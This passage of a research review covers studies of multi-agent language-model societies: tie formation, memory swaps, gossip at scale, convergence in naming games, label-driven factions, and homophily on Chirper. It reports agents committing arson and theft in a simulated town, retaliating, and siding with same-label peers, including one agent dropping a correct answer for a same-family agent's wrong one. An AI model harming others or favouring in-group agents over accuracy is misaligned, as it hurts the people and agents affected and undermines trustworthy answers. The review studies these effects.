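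One of their neighbours, Kade, did respond to Flora. Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, after Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions there. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that agents take on the norms of those around them. But Kade retaliated only against the agent that had harmed it, and an agent absorbing the town's norms would probably have stolen from others too.

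## Fifty agents run ten times: which ties recur

Akkil and colleagues published figures from only one run of each town in Emergence World, so readers can't tell whether Flora and Mira would turn to crime again in a second run of the mixed town. To address this problem, Alisch and colleagues started the same world of fifty agents ten times and recorded in each run which pairs of agents kept in touch.

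### A world without goals

Each agent had a persona from a public collection of invented Americans and ran on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters. Agents could communicate on three platforms:

- the plaza, a public feed like Twitter, with posts, comments, likes and follows
- the wire, for private messages
- the parlor, for shared group workspaces

The agents had no assigned tasks, roles or goals, and they couldn't starve. An agent woke when it received a notification or after 30 minutes without activity. It could then read, reply, post, write to its own memory, or stop. The ten worlds ran for 700 hours in total. All started with the same personas, the same schedule and empty memories, so they differed only because of randomness in the model's word choices and the resulting differences in timing.

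At eleven checkpoints over the first 65 hours, the researchers copied each agent, including its persona and memory, and gave the copy personality tests outside the world. The original agents never saw the questions, so they couldn't remember them or mention them to others, and the testing couldn't change what happened next.

### From broad contact to lasting pairs

In the first hours, almost every agent was in contact with others. The average number of contacts then fell to a low level and stayed there in all ten worlds. To describe this decline, Alisch and colleagues sorted each pair of agents every hour into one of four states: never in contact, in contact for fewer than seven hours in a row, in contact for seven or more, or silent after earlier contact.

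Each hour, 56.5% of ties less than seven hours old fell silent, and 4.2% reached seven hours. Silent pairs resumed contact 1.4% of the time. Pairs past seven hours stayed in contact from one hour to the next 81% of the time.

The 4.2% is an hourly rate, so it understates how many ties eventually last. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, and in an average world about 81 of them (6.6%) became lasting pairs. If every pair had the same 81% chance of continuing each hour, a pair that had reached seven hours would stay in contact for about five more. If the chance were close to 90%, as another estimate from the same worlds suggests, it would stay in contact for about ten more. By either estimate, a typical lasting pair was in contact for less than a day in a world that ran for nearly three days.

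The average modularity of 0.43 quoted earlier is for the network of all contacts, including ties that lasted an hour, so we can learn little from it about the pairs that stayed in contact.

### Do the same pairs come back?

Alisch and colleagues compared the recurring pairs with the two baselines described earlier. The simple one gives every pair the same 6.6% chance of lasting, and the stricter one shuffles each agent's partners but keeps the number of partners the same.

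Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more of the ten worlds. The simple baseline predicts 3.5 such pairs and the stricter one predicts 12.2. None of the stricter baseline's 400 shuffles per world matched the real count. Six pairs lasted in five or more worlds, compared with the 2.2 that the stricter baseline predicts, and one of them lasted in seven.

These pairs are a small share of the 544 that lasted in at least one world, 370 of which lasted in only one. Based on the published counts, a pair that lasted in one world had about an 11% chance of lasting in any other given world, compared with about 9% under the stricter baseline and 6.6% under the simple one. So most of the increase over the simple baseline again comes from sociable agents.

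A single run is a much better guide to the overall shape of this society. Alisch and colleagues call 32 of 37 measures stable, including the rates at which ties form and end. Their criterion is lenient, since a measure passes if its standard deviation across worlds is below 71% of its average. But the typical measure varied by only 17%.

The extra recurrence may come from the schedule rather than the agents' characters. Every world used the same schedule, so two agents that woke at similar times at the start may have found each other first in several worlds. The stricter baseline doesn't control for this. Shuffling the schedule between runs would show whether the same pairs still formed ties.

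### What the first conversation predicted

The distance between two agents' personality test results did not predict whether they formed a lasting pair (p > 0.75), and pairs with similar persona texts lasted only slightly more often.

The tone of the first conversation was more informative. The researchers scored every message for 11 emotions, such as "loving" or "afraid", and 241 character traits, using probes that measure how strongly a concept registers in a language model's internal activations. The models that read the messages were different from the ones that wrote them, so the scores describe the text and aren't evidence of what the agents "felt".

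Each pair received two scores based on its first two hours of contact. The first measured whether both agents differed from the average agent in the same direction, and the second measured whether both differed from it by a lot. Two unusually affectionate agents would score high on both, while an unusually affectionate agent paired with an unusually hostile one would score high only on the second.

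Pairs that were both matched and extreme became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate when judged by emotions and 1.30 times when judged by traits. Neither being matched nor being extreme made a significant difference on its own. The least promising mismatched pairs became lasting pairs at 0.69 times the usual rate for emotions and 0.59 times for traits. The effect is modest in absolute terms, since 1.30 times an hourly rate of 4.2% is only about 5.5%.

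Agents' activity and early exchanges were better predictors of which pairs lasted than their emotional expression was. Alisch and colleagues trained a predictor on nine worlds, tested it on the tenth, and scored it by how often it ranked a pair that lasted above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Matched and extreme expression scored 0.65. Together, how much the two agents said in the first two hours, whether both replied, and how active they had been before meeting scored 0.75. Adding the emotional measures to the amount of talk and replies improved the score by 0.001. Agents that talk a lot when they first meet tend to keep talking, and their emotional tone may matter only because it goes along with a lively exchange.

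### Swapping personas and memories

The next experiment tested whether an agent's behaviour comes from its persona or from what has happened to it. In a separate world, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose test results were far from everyone else's. They then gave its memory to copies of 20 ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also gave the authoritarian persona the memories of ordinary agents.

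Swapping either the memory or the persona moved the results about 60% of the way towards those of the authoritarian agent. Memory had slightly more effect than persona (p = 0.02). All 20 comparisons used the same authoritarian agent, so the balance might differ for other characters.

In a swap inside a running world, inactivity passed from one agent to another through memory. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting by the end of its world. When an ordinary agent restarted with the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history, it also did nothing for 24 hours, while an unaltered copy of the ordinary agent took 49 actions in the same period.

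The researchers also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who had different lasting partners. With Leonard's history, Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 messages in a day, 37% of them to Leonard's old partners and 10% to her own. In an unaltered copy of the world, it sent 53, all to her own partners. Leonard's partner Mary sent his account 574 messages in the unaltered copy but none after the swap, although it wrote to her 272 times. She sent 30 to Jacquelynn's account, which now had his history.

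Mary's switch is the closest the experiment comes to an agent choosing a partner by behavior rather than by account name. But it's one example, and 30 messages are far fewer than 574. Researchers could use the same method to test loyalty in a society that does have factions. They could swap the memories of two agents from rival groups, keep their names and personas the same, and see which side each agent takes and whether its old allies still help it.

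### Other models build other networks

Replacing the model or the personas changed the networks considerably:

| Agents | Worlds | Lasting partners per agent (out of 49) | Share of lasting contact with the main partner | More recurring pairs than the stricter baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original personas | 10 | 3.2 | 58% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout, original personas | 10 | 2.6 | 61% | No |
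| Qwen3.5, two other persona collections | 5 each | About 5 | 47% and 50% | No |
| Qwen3.5, personas based on surveys of real people | 5 | 13 | 25% | No |
| GLM-4.5-Air, original personas | 1 | 23 | 13% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, original personas | 1 | 39 | 5% | Not tested |

The results with Llama 4 Scout, an older open-weight model from Meta, are the strongest evidence against the idea that particular pairs belong together. Its agents also settled into a few close ties, so the same pairs could have recurred. Eleven pairs lasted in three or more worlds, about half the 21.4 that the stricter baseline predicts, and none lasted in four. If recurrence had been as strong as with Qwen3.5, the chance of finding no pair that lasted in four would have been about 2%. The link between the first conversation and lasting contact also disappeared.

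The five-world results are less conclusive because Alisch and colleagues also couldn't reliably detect the recurrence in random sets of five of their original ten worlds.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an agent had lasting contact with 39 of the 49 others. This is probably because reading counts as contact, so an agent that skims the public feed every hour has lasting contact with nearly everyone who posts. The researchers describe these agents' engagement with the world as shallow.

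Recurring pairs are not factions. The experiment didn't measure whether partners defended each other in arguments or treated outsiders worse. The agents also had no goals or resources, so they had nothing to gain from an alliance. Alisch and colleagues suggest that the agents may have narrowed to a few partners because they had no goals, and expect broader networks where agents share a task or compete for scarce resources.

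### Why gossip and punishment fail in larger groups

Fifty agents is a small society. In a larger one, an agent may never meet the same partner twice or hear what that partner did to others. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, look for a way to predict which kinds of social behaviour will survive such growth before anyone pays for a large run. They write the effect of a mechanism in a population of N agents as

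E(N) = Σ q(N) × Δ(N) + interactions

The sum covers each route by which information can reach a decision. For gossip, q is the share of decisions in which the agent has heard a report about its current partner, and Δ is how much such a report changes what the agent does. The "interactions" are effects that routes have only in combination. If q falls to zero, gossip no longer affects decisions, even if every agent would still respond to a report.

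Wu and Xiao first tested this on simple rule-based programs without a language model. In one, agents met random partners and cooperated unless they remembered that the partner had cheated them. Each agent remembered 20 past moves. Cooperation collapsed between 20 and 40 agents. This is plausible because the chance of having met the current partner in the last 20 rounds falls from about 66% with 19 possible partners to about 41% with 39. Cooperation returned when the researchers fixed who met whom.

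In another program, the victim of a selfish act told four random agents about it. The share of decisions informed by this gossip fell from 75% in a population of 10 to 1.3% in a population of 1,000, and punishment of selfish agents almost vanished. When a public record listed every selfish act instead, about 93% of decisions were informed and punishment stayed strong at every population size.

The population at which gossip fails grows in proportion to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long they remember it. If each agent sends out reports in half of all rounds and tells four others, who remember for ten rounds, about 0.5 × 4 × 10 = 20 reports about it are live at any time. In a population of 201, about 10% of the others will know what it did. Simulations closely matched this estimate when agents had unlimited memory. An earlier test with room for only 20 reports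 per agent failed, probably because new reports pushed out old ones.

The researchers then had language models play a game in which an agent can give up one credit so that its partner receives three. A Claude Sonnet model usually gave when it had no information about its partner, but stopped giving when it read that the partner had refused to give to someone else. A similar report about a third agent had no detectable effect. When one agent was programmed to be selfish, agents in a population of 8 passed on notes and punished ten times. In a population of 64, no note reached the relevant agent in any of 945 decisions, so the lack of punishment there came from missing information rather than a more forgiving model.

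The wording of a report can also make agents' behavior depend on the size of their society. Wu and Xiao told an agent running on a DeepSeek model that three participants had complained about its partner, and included what percentage of the population that was. The agent never gave when the population was 8 (37.5%), but it gave 50% of the time when the population was 40, 71% when it was 200 and 88% when it was 1,000. When the reports left out the percentage, Wu and Xiao detected no effect of population size on any of the four models they tested.

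Their evidence from running societies of language models is still thin, because it covers only two sizes and one game. Absolute levels of giving were also unstable. The share of agents that gave without any information rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days under the same model name. They also predicted in advance that a Claude model would ignore the stated population size, but it didn't.

These results suggest that a faction relying on private knowledge of who is loyal will struggle to grow. A member of a ten-agent group may know how every other member behaved last week, but in a thousand-agent society it will mostly meet strangers. A public membership list or visible badge could let members recognize each other, but a badge doesn't show whether an agent has been loyal.

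### Agreement in larger groups

Size can also make a group's choice more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the naming game discussed earlier. Randomly paired agents chose between two words, such as "her" and "his", and earned 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The researchers tested four models and eleven word pairs, with 1,000 runs for each combination of model, word pair and population size.

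Running thousands of agents this way would be expensive, so the researchers recorded the probability of each word in every state an agent could be in, then drew choices from these stored probabilities without calling the model again. An agent that remembers at most five encounters has only 1,365 possible states, counting the empty memory it starts with. The results closely matched real model calls in three checks.

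In small populations, the winning word depended partly on luck. As populations grew, one word won more often, until it won every time. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% over four increasing population sizes. A few early matches can tip a small group towards either word, but in a large group these chance effects average out and the model's slight bias determines the winner. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

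Populations sometimes settled on a different word from the one a single agent preferred. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight" on their own, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Two models whose agents had similar individual preferences could also settle on different words. A test of one agent, or of a group of 20, could therefore give the wrong idea of what 10,000 copies would agree on.

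Larger populations can also fail to agree when every agent sees everyone's opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that an agent's probability of adopting an opinion follows

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents holding one opinion minus the share holding the other, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of agents hold an opinion, so that m = 0.2. If β is 2, each agent has a 69% chance of adopting it, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 55%, and the majority shrinks. Agreement therefore requires β above 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that β falls as the group grows, so there is a critical size beyond which agents practically can't agree. This size increases exponentially with a model's language ability, and for the best models of 2024 it exceeded the size of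 typical informal human groups.

A strong pull in small groups doesn't guarantee agreement in large ones. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which re-analyses this result, puts β at about 7 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for a DeepSeek model, yet GPT-4o loses agreement first as groups grow. Agreement depends on whether β eventually drops below 1 as the model reads about larger groups.

Agents can also fail to agree when their preferences don't conflict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups to settle on a number when no agent preferred one number over another. Agreement was unreliable even without saboteurs, and larger groups were less likely to agree. Most failures happened because the agents ran out of time or stopped making progress.

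Some results do not depend on size. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studies social norms with agents that contribute to a shared pot. In a population of 12, the effects of the experimental conditions were similar whether agents played in groups of three, four or six. With 16 agents, there was weak evidence that the effect of asking agents what they expected faded in groups of eight. These differences in size are small compared with the increase from 8 to 64 agents that stopped punishment altogether.

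One of Wu and Xiao's rule-based programs shows how camps can form without loyalty, although none of these agreement experiments tested for factions. Each agent repeatedly adopted the majority opinion among itself and four others. When agents sampled the four from the whole population, they all reached the same opinion at every population size tested. When the four were always an agent's nearest neighbours on a ring, populations of about 30 or more froze into separate blocks with opposite opinions. Adding some long-range contacts restored agreement.

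Agents in those blocks permanently agree with their neighbours and disagree with outsiders, although no agent favours anyone. The fifty Qwen3.5 agents had about three lasting partners each, so their contact may have been similarly local, but Alisch and colleagues did not track their opinions. Researchers could tell a frozen block from a faction by connecting a few of its members to the other side and seeing whether they change their minds.

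## Groups that split along visible labels

The blocks of opinion on Wu and Xiao's ring stopped changing because each agent heard only from its neighbours. Even when agents can write to anyone, a name or a colour beside each one can be enough to divide them into camps.

In 1971, Henri Tajfel and three colleagues published experiments that found a similar bias in people. They sorted participants into groups on a trivial basis, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred, and had them divide rewards between members of both groups. Participants favoured their own group, and some gave up gains for it to stay further ahead of the other. Psychologists call this design the minimal group paradigm because the groups are little more than labels. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) note in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that the bias requires no shared history, ideology or personal contact.

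### Two games with a shared goal

Del Giudice and colleagues looked for a similar effect in groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents. The agents ran on open-weight models from up to five families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). Some groups had equal numbers from each family, and others had more agents from one family than from any other. In each round, every agent voted and sent a short message to two others of its choice. No agent had a persona, a private goal or a reward for siding with its own family.

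In Leader Election, the group chooses a representative to speak to humans on its behalf. It succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote each round on removing a member, which requires about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a set size within 20 rounds for the smaller groups or 30 for the largest.

Exclusion's design can encourage factions. The winning size equals the size of the smallest family, so when labels are visible, agents can identify that family as a ready-made set of survivors. The prompt also includes "You WIN" as the outcome if few enough agents remain, but doesn't specify whether a removed agent shares the win, so an agent could reasonably conclude that it needs allies.

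The researchers kept the models and rules the same and varied only what agents could see about one another:

- **No labels:** agents appear as a number, such as agent_0.
- **True labels:** each agent's number comes with its real model family, and its own prompt introduces it as, for example, "a Qwen agent".
- **Shuffled labels:** every agent carries the name of a family it doesn't belong to.
- **Neutral colours:** teal, coral, silver, violet and maroon replace the family names, in one version matching the real families and in another shuffled.

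When researchers asked models which family they belonged to, those with a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their real family in only 11%.

### How the researchers recognised a split

The same-label ratio is the average link in the agreement graph within labels, divided by the average across them. With true labels, this ratio ranged from 1.65 to 2.46 in Leader Election and from 2.98 to 4.72 in Exclusion.

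These figures reflect both whom agents write to and whose votes they follow, because a pair that never makes contact counts as zero. Suppose every agent writes to all of its own family but only half of the outsiders, and a recipient's next vote matches the sender's half the time, whether or not the sender is family. The average link is then 0.5 inside families and 0.25 between them, a ratio of 2, even though agents are no more easily persuaded by their own family than by outsiders.

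The researchers also ran Louvain on the votes that matched and used adjusted mutual information (AMI) to compare the resulting groups with the labels. Their rule that all four tests must agree guards against flukes, but the tests ask only whether the ratio and AMI are reliably above chance, so a weak split can pass as well as a strong one. The AMI values show how strong each split was:

| What agents could see | AMI in Leader Election | AMI in Exclusion | Settings that split |
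|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0 of 12 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 12 of 12 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 12 of 12 |
| Shuffled colours | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 | 12 of 12 |

Unshuffled colours also split the group in every setting. Making the families equal in size did not change whether a group split, so the cause wasn't simply a majority turning against the rest.

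These groups are factions only in a limited sense by the definition used here. Del Giudice and colleagues add up votes over a whole game and don't check whether the same agents side with each other from one period or game to the next. The groups aren't coalitions, because their members gained nothing by voting together.

### What the split cost

On average, success in the two games fell from 96% without labels to 81% with true labels. Labelled groups also needed about 30% more rounds and wrote 55% more text, measured in tokens. The averages for success and rounds leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible even without labels (eight wins in 100 runs, and none with labels).

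The damage varied. Leader Election with nine agents fell only from 100% to 96%, while Exclusion with twelve fell from 82.5% to 50%. One way camps could lose at Exclusion is by running out of votes. With three families of three, two families together have the six votes needed to remove members of the third. Once they have removed all three of its members, each side has three agents and a removal takes four votes, so the game stalls until an agent votes against its own family.

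Labels also made groups less accurate on questions with a right answer. Groups discussed 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark and elected a leader, whose answer counted for everyone. With true labels, the success rate fell from 82% to 75% for nine agents and from 72% to 64% for twelve. In one game, a Qwen agent with the correct answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, explaining that "Qwen models are usually reliable". By the next round it had switched to the wrong answer itself, and the group then elected the agent it had voted for.

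Since the researchers changed only the labels, the labels must have caused both the split and the extra token use. It is less certain that the split caused the extra use, because labels also give an agent more to think and write about, even in a group that stays united. It would help to check whether, among runs in the same setting, the most divided groups also used the most tokens.

### Whose votes agents lean towards

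Models from the same family might agree because they were built alike and write alike. To test this, the researchers calculated the probability each agent's model assigned to its peers' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probability to text from their own family, even when the labels were shuffled. Agents might therefore be able to detect family similarities in style, but the camps didn't follow them.

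They then calculated the probability that an agent's model assigned, just before the agent voted, to casting the same vote as each of its peers. Without labels, this probability hardly depended on whether the peer was from the same family. With true labels, agents leaned towards the votes of their own family, and with shuffled labels they leaned towards the votes of agents with the same false label. This is good evidence that labels affect how agents vote as well as whom they write to.

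Del Giudice and colleagues call this measure an "adoption score", a name that may overstate what it shows. They define the score using the vote a peer casts in the same round. Two agents labelled Gemma could lean towards the same candidate because both saw a Gemma on the list, without either following the other.

The strength of the effect also depended on the model. In Exclusion with twelve agents and true labels, GPT-OSS agents did not lean towards their own family's votes. When the researchers removed Gemma, the groups still split in every labelled setting, but AMI in Leader Election with true labels fell from 0.30–0.53 to 0.22–0.27.

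### Why a label might matter

The shuffled labels rule out the idea that the camps formed simply because similar models vote alike. If that were the cause, the camps would have matched the real families regardless of the labels. They did so in only two settings, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. Giving everyone a false label in such a group forces all the members of one real family to share a label, so some overlap was unavoidable. In worlds such as Emergence World's mixed town, differences between companies' models may therefore not be enough to sort agents into camps if the agents can't see those differences.

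In Exclusion, shuffled colours produced even cleaner splits than shuffled family names. Colours have no reputation for reliability, so brand reputation is not necessary for groups to split. Three other explanations remain possible, because they all predict that agents will follow whatever label is visible.

Agents may use the label as an easy way to agree. In the first round of Leader Election, an agent knows only each candidate's number and label, so "vote for the Qwen" is a simple rule to agree on. In Exclusion, "keep the Qwens" also gives the right number of survivors, which may explain why that game split more sharply. However, groups with true labels took ten or eleven rounds on average to elect a leader, while groups without labels took seven or eight. If agents were using labels to agree, the labels worked poorly because each family had its own favourite.

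Labels also influence agents that have no need to agree. Soffer and colleagues gave a single agent questions with one correct answer and showed it seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Across twelve open-weight models, the agent switched to their answer 13.3% of the time without labels, 16.4% when the peers shared its arbitrary colour group, and 4.2% when they belonged to the other group. Distrust of outsiders therefore had a stronger effect than trust in insiders. Asking the models to reason step by step first removed most of the difference, with rates of 6.7% without labels, 8.0% for the same group and 4.8% for the other group. But Del Giudice's agents often wrote thousands of characters of reasoning before voting and still split, so reasoning does not reliably prevent the effect.

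A second possibility is that the agents have a general preference for their own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested this in societies of eight agents with arbitrary group names. An agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. When agents could keep nothing for themselves, twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models tested strongly favoured their own group, by a median of about 6 points. When agents could also keep points, the median fell to about 2.

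Chen then gave agents invented records of ten earlier rounds. If the record showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism nearly vanished. If it showed the agent's own group giving more to the other group, all fifteen models did the same. An agent with a fixed loyalty to its own group should have kept some preference for it. Chen concludes that agents copy how they have seen their group behave, and use labels to extend that behaviour to strangers.

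The agents may also be role-playing human tribalism. Their messages in Leader Election read like party politics. One Qwen agent labelled GPT announced that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence" and switched its vote to help build "a unified Gpt front". An agent labelled Nemotron planned in the first round of Exclusion to coordinate with other Nemotrons, before any of them had done anything for it. Chen found that one sentence of the prompt, a reminder that the agent would "receive nothing either way", encouraged this role-play. With GPT-4.1 mini, deleting it cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter.

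Imitating the textbook story doesn't by itself explain why agents turned against their own group after seeing it favour outsiders, because that doesn't happen in the story. The findings are consistent if the label suggests an opening move from a familiar kind of story, and agents then copy others with the same label. In Del Giudice's games, agents lost nothing by siding with their own label, and Chen found that labels had the strongest effect under that condition.

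Two changes to Leader Election would help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could give each agent a bonus whenever the elected leader has a different label from its own. Agents that are acting out a rivalry should ignore the bonus, and agents that respond to payoffs should vote across labels. Researchers could also program a few agents to vote across labels in the opening rounds, to see whether others with the same label copy them.

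### Small models, short games and two messages

Del Giudice's main experiments used only models that were small by current standards, none of them leading commercial systems, and newer models may behave differently. Chen found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 initially divided points evenly, with or without labels. When shown a record of groups favouring themselves, however, both gave their own group between 5 and 6 points more than the other. The gap for Claude Opus 5.5 was only 0.8 points. A group of Astra agents might therefore never split on its own but still take sides if it shared a platform with agents that did. The mix of agents may matter, because *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) found, in simulations of simple learning programs with arbitrary labels, that a population's division depends on both how strong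 the bias is and how many members have it.

Smaller models may also be slower to disregard a label. When Chen's records showed a stingy member of the agent's own group and a generous outsider, the eleven stronger OpenAI models rewarded the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Agents have little time to build up such records in a 20-round game. A longer game might weaken the camps as agents learn who is helpful, or strengthen them as each side remembers what the other did.

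These results are also hard to extrapolate to larger societies. In Leader Election with true labels, AMI fell from 0.43–0.53 with nine agents to 0.24–0.28 with 25, but the number of families also rose from three to five, so group size may not explain the drop. The group-size effects that Flint and colleagues found are another reason not to assume that a thousand agents would behave like 25.

The limit of two recipients per message may have widened the split. In a group with three members per family, each agent has exactly two relatives, so it can write only to its own family. Agents could therefore choose the kind of isolation that Wu and Xiao's ring imposed. The researchers did not test a version in which every message reaches the whole group, which would show how much of the split depends on agents being able to talk only to their own side.

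## Chirper and simulated social media: who follows whom

In Del Giudice's games, the researchers assigned the labels, and each agent could write to only two others per round. On a social network, agents choose whom to follow from hundreds or thousands of accounts, and nobody asks them to elect or remove anyone. Evidence on these choices comes from a public platform for AI agents and from simulated platforms where researchers control the feed.

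### How Chirper works

Chirper.ai opened in April 2023 and looks like X (formerly Twitter), but a language model runs every account. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), a person creates an agent by writing a short description of its identity, interests and personality. The platform adds this description to a longer prompt that tells the agent to act autonomously, pursue its own goals and build relationships. After that, the person can only watch. At each turn, the agent picks from a few candidate actions, such as following a particular account or liking one of several posts. It sees short summaries of other accounts and a note on whether past encounters with them went well.

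Fadaei and colleagues collected records from May 2023 to April 2024, covering about 70,000 agents, more than 140 million posts and 1.6 million follows. They analysed the 20,080 English-language agents with at least 100 posts, who had made about 825,000 follows among themselves. Chirper ran many models at once and moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023, so the findings don't describe any single model. (The study names Claude 3.7 as the main model of the period, which must be a mistake, because Anthropic released it in 2025.)

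### Do members of a community post alike?

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, studied 32,000 Chirper agents and 7 million English posts from roughly the same year. They tested for homophily in three steps:

1. A program turned each post into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the lists for each agent.
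2. A community detection algorithm divided the follow network into groups, and the researchers dropped any group with less than 1% of the agents.
3. For each agent, they compared its average similarity to its own group with its average similarity to 100 random agents outside it.

Agents' posts were 1.22 times as similar to those of their own group as to those of outsiders. Members of communities found in a random network wouldn't post alike, so the groups probably reflect something real. The difference is modest, though, and shared interests could explain it. AI, anime and cats were among the most common subjects of the descriptions people wrote for their agents, which Hashemi and Macy call backstories. If agents follow others with similar backstories, members of the same community will post about similar things.

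Similar agents may have chosen each other, or they may have become similar after one followed the other. To check the first possibility, Hashemi and Macy compared each agent's similarity to the accounts it followed with its similarity to accounts it didn't follow, month by month. The ratio averaged 1.91. This is a ratio of similarities, not of probabilities, so it doesn't support their description of agents as 1.91 times more likely to follow similar accounts. It's unclear whether they used only posts written before the follow. If they averaged all of an agent's posts, any convergence after the follow would inflate the figure.

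To check the second possibility, Hashemi and Macy tracked how the similarity between linked agents changed as their connection aged. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year, including among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Agents' posts also drifted away from their own backstories. Both changes are consistent with agents influencing their followers, but the whole site may have been converging. Chirper changed models that year, and the posts became easier for a detector of AI-written text to recognise, which suggests a common style. A fair test would also track pairs that never linked, but they describe no such comparison.

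### Gendered language and following

Fadaei and colleagues tested the same two explanations on one trait, how masculine or feminine an agent's language was. They combined each agent's posts from each week into one document and had GPT-4o mini score it from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). The same method identified the user's gender 84% of the time on 1,000 human Twitter profiles. Individual agents' scores often rose and fell from week to week.

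Agents nevertheless tended to follow others with similar scores. Followers' scores were positively correlated with those of the accounts they followed in every week of the year. The researchers compared this with 100 degree-preserving random networks per week, and another 100 that also kept the tendency of well-connected agents to link to one another. The correlation stayed close to zero in both sets, so the popularity of some accounts can't alone explain the pattern.

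They then estimated how a difference in score affected the odds that one agent would start following another. In the first eight weeks, increasing the difference by one standard deviation lowered the odds by 17.5%. The effect then faded, and in weeks 17 to 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts unlike themselves. The preference for similar accounts returned towards the end of the year.

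Influence, measured as the movement of an agent's score towards the average score of the accounts it followed, appeared later. In a simple regression, when that average was one standard deviation higher, the agent's next weekly change was 0.02 standard deviations higher in weeks 33 to 40 and 0.05 in weeks 41 to 48. An agent and the accounts it follows may be reacting to the same news, so the researchers repeated the estimate using only the part of the followed accounts' scores that could be predicted from accounts two steps away. This gave 0.07 and 0.25. The larger figures assume that accounts two steps away affect an agent only through the accounts it follows, which is doubtful on a site where agents can search for any post and browse what is trending.

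Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents sort by gender even without explicit gender variables. But they also write that the initial prompts assign gender, and people could enter one when they created an agent. The gender score also reflects subject matter. In their published examples, GPT-4o mini counted adventure and archaeology as masculine and posts about feelings as feminine, and it gave a week of posts about extreme sports a score of 20. Two accounts that follow each other because both write about extreme sports would therefore count as evidence of gender homophily.

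Chirper's recommendations may also explain some of the similarity between agents and the accounts they follow. If the candidate lists tend to include accounts with interests similar to the agent's own, agents will follow similar accounts even if they accept suggestions at random. Neither study's random baseline controls for which accounts each agent saw.

### Liberals and conservatives on Chirper

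Politics is a more obvious source of factions than gendered language. Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o mini classify political posts and found 1,678 clearly liberal agents and 310 clearly conservative ones. The agents seem to sort strongly by politics, since follows between the two sides were 34% as common as group sizes would predict, compared with 53% in a human network.

Assortativity, which also accounts for how many links each side has, gives a different result. It is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete separation, and it was 0.13 on Chirper and 0.58 in the human network. The two measures can both be right if conservatives, who were 16% of these agents, had only about 5% of the links. In that case, cross-party follows were only about 13% rarer than chance, and most of the apparent gap arose because conservative agents had few links to anyone.

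A third measure, which records how far each agent's follows lean to one side, was 0.78 on Chirper, about twice as high as among humans. Hashemi and Macy interpret this as heightened polarisation. But Chirper had more than five liberals for every conservative, so even an agent that followed accounts at random would follow mostly liberals.

### A simulated platform with party members

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform to test ways of making social media less divisive. They gave 500 GPT-4o mini agents personas based on a survey of American voters, including party, ideology, religion and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Its feed showed five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from others.

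The E–I index measures party clustering as the number of links between parties minus the number within them, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of follows stayed within a party. With two equal parties, random following would give an index of about 0. An algorithm given only the follow network also found clusters that closely matched the parties.

The top tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

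Larooij and Törnberg then changed the platform in six ways:

| Version | Followers of the most-followed agent | Party clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | −0.84 |
| Newest posts first, instead of popular ones | 56 | Not reduced |
| Less visibility for popular posts | 132 | No measurable effect |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| More posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | −0.74 |
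| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | Largely unchanged |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Largely unchanged |

Larooij and Törnberg argue that party clustering and inequality both arise even without recommendation algorithms or any attempt to maximise engagement. The claim is well supported for clustering, which survived every change they made, but less convincing for inequality. Half of the original feed consisted of popular posts, and when the researchers replaced these with the newest posts, the most-followed agent lost almost three quarters of its followers.

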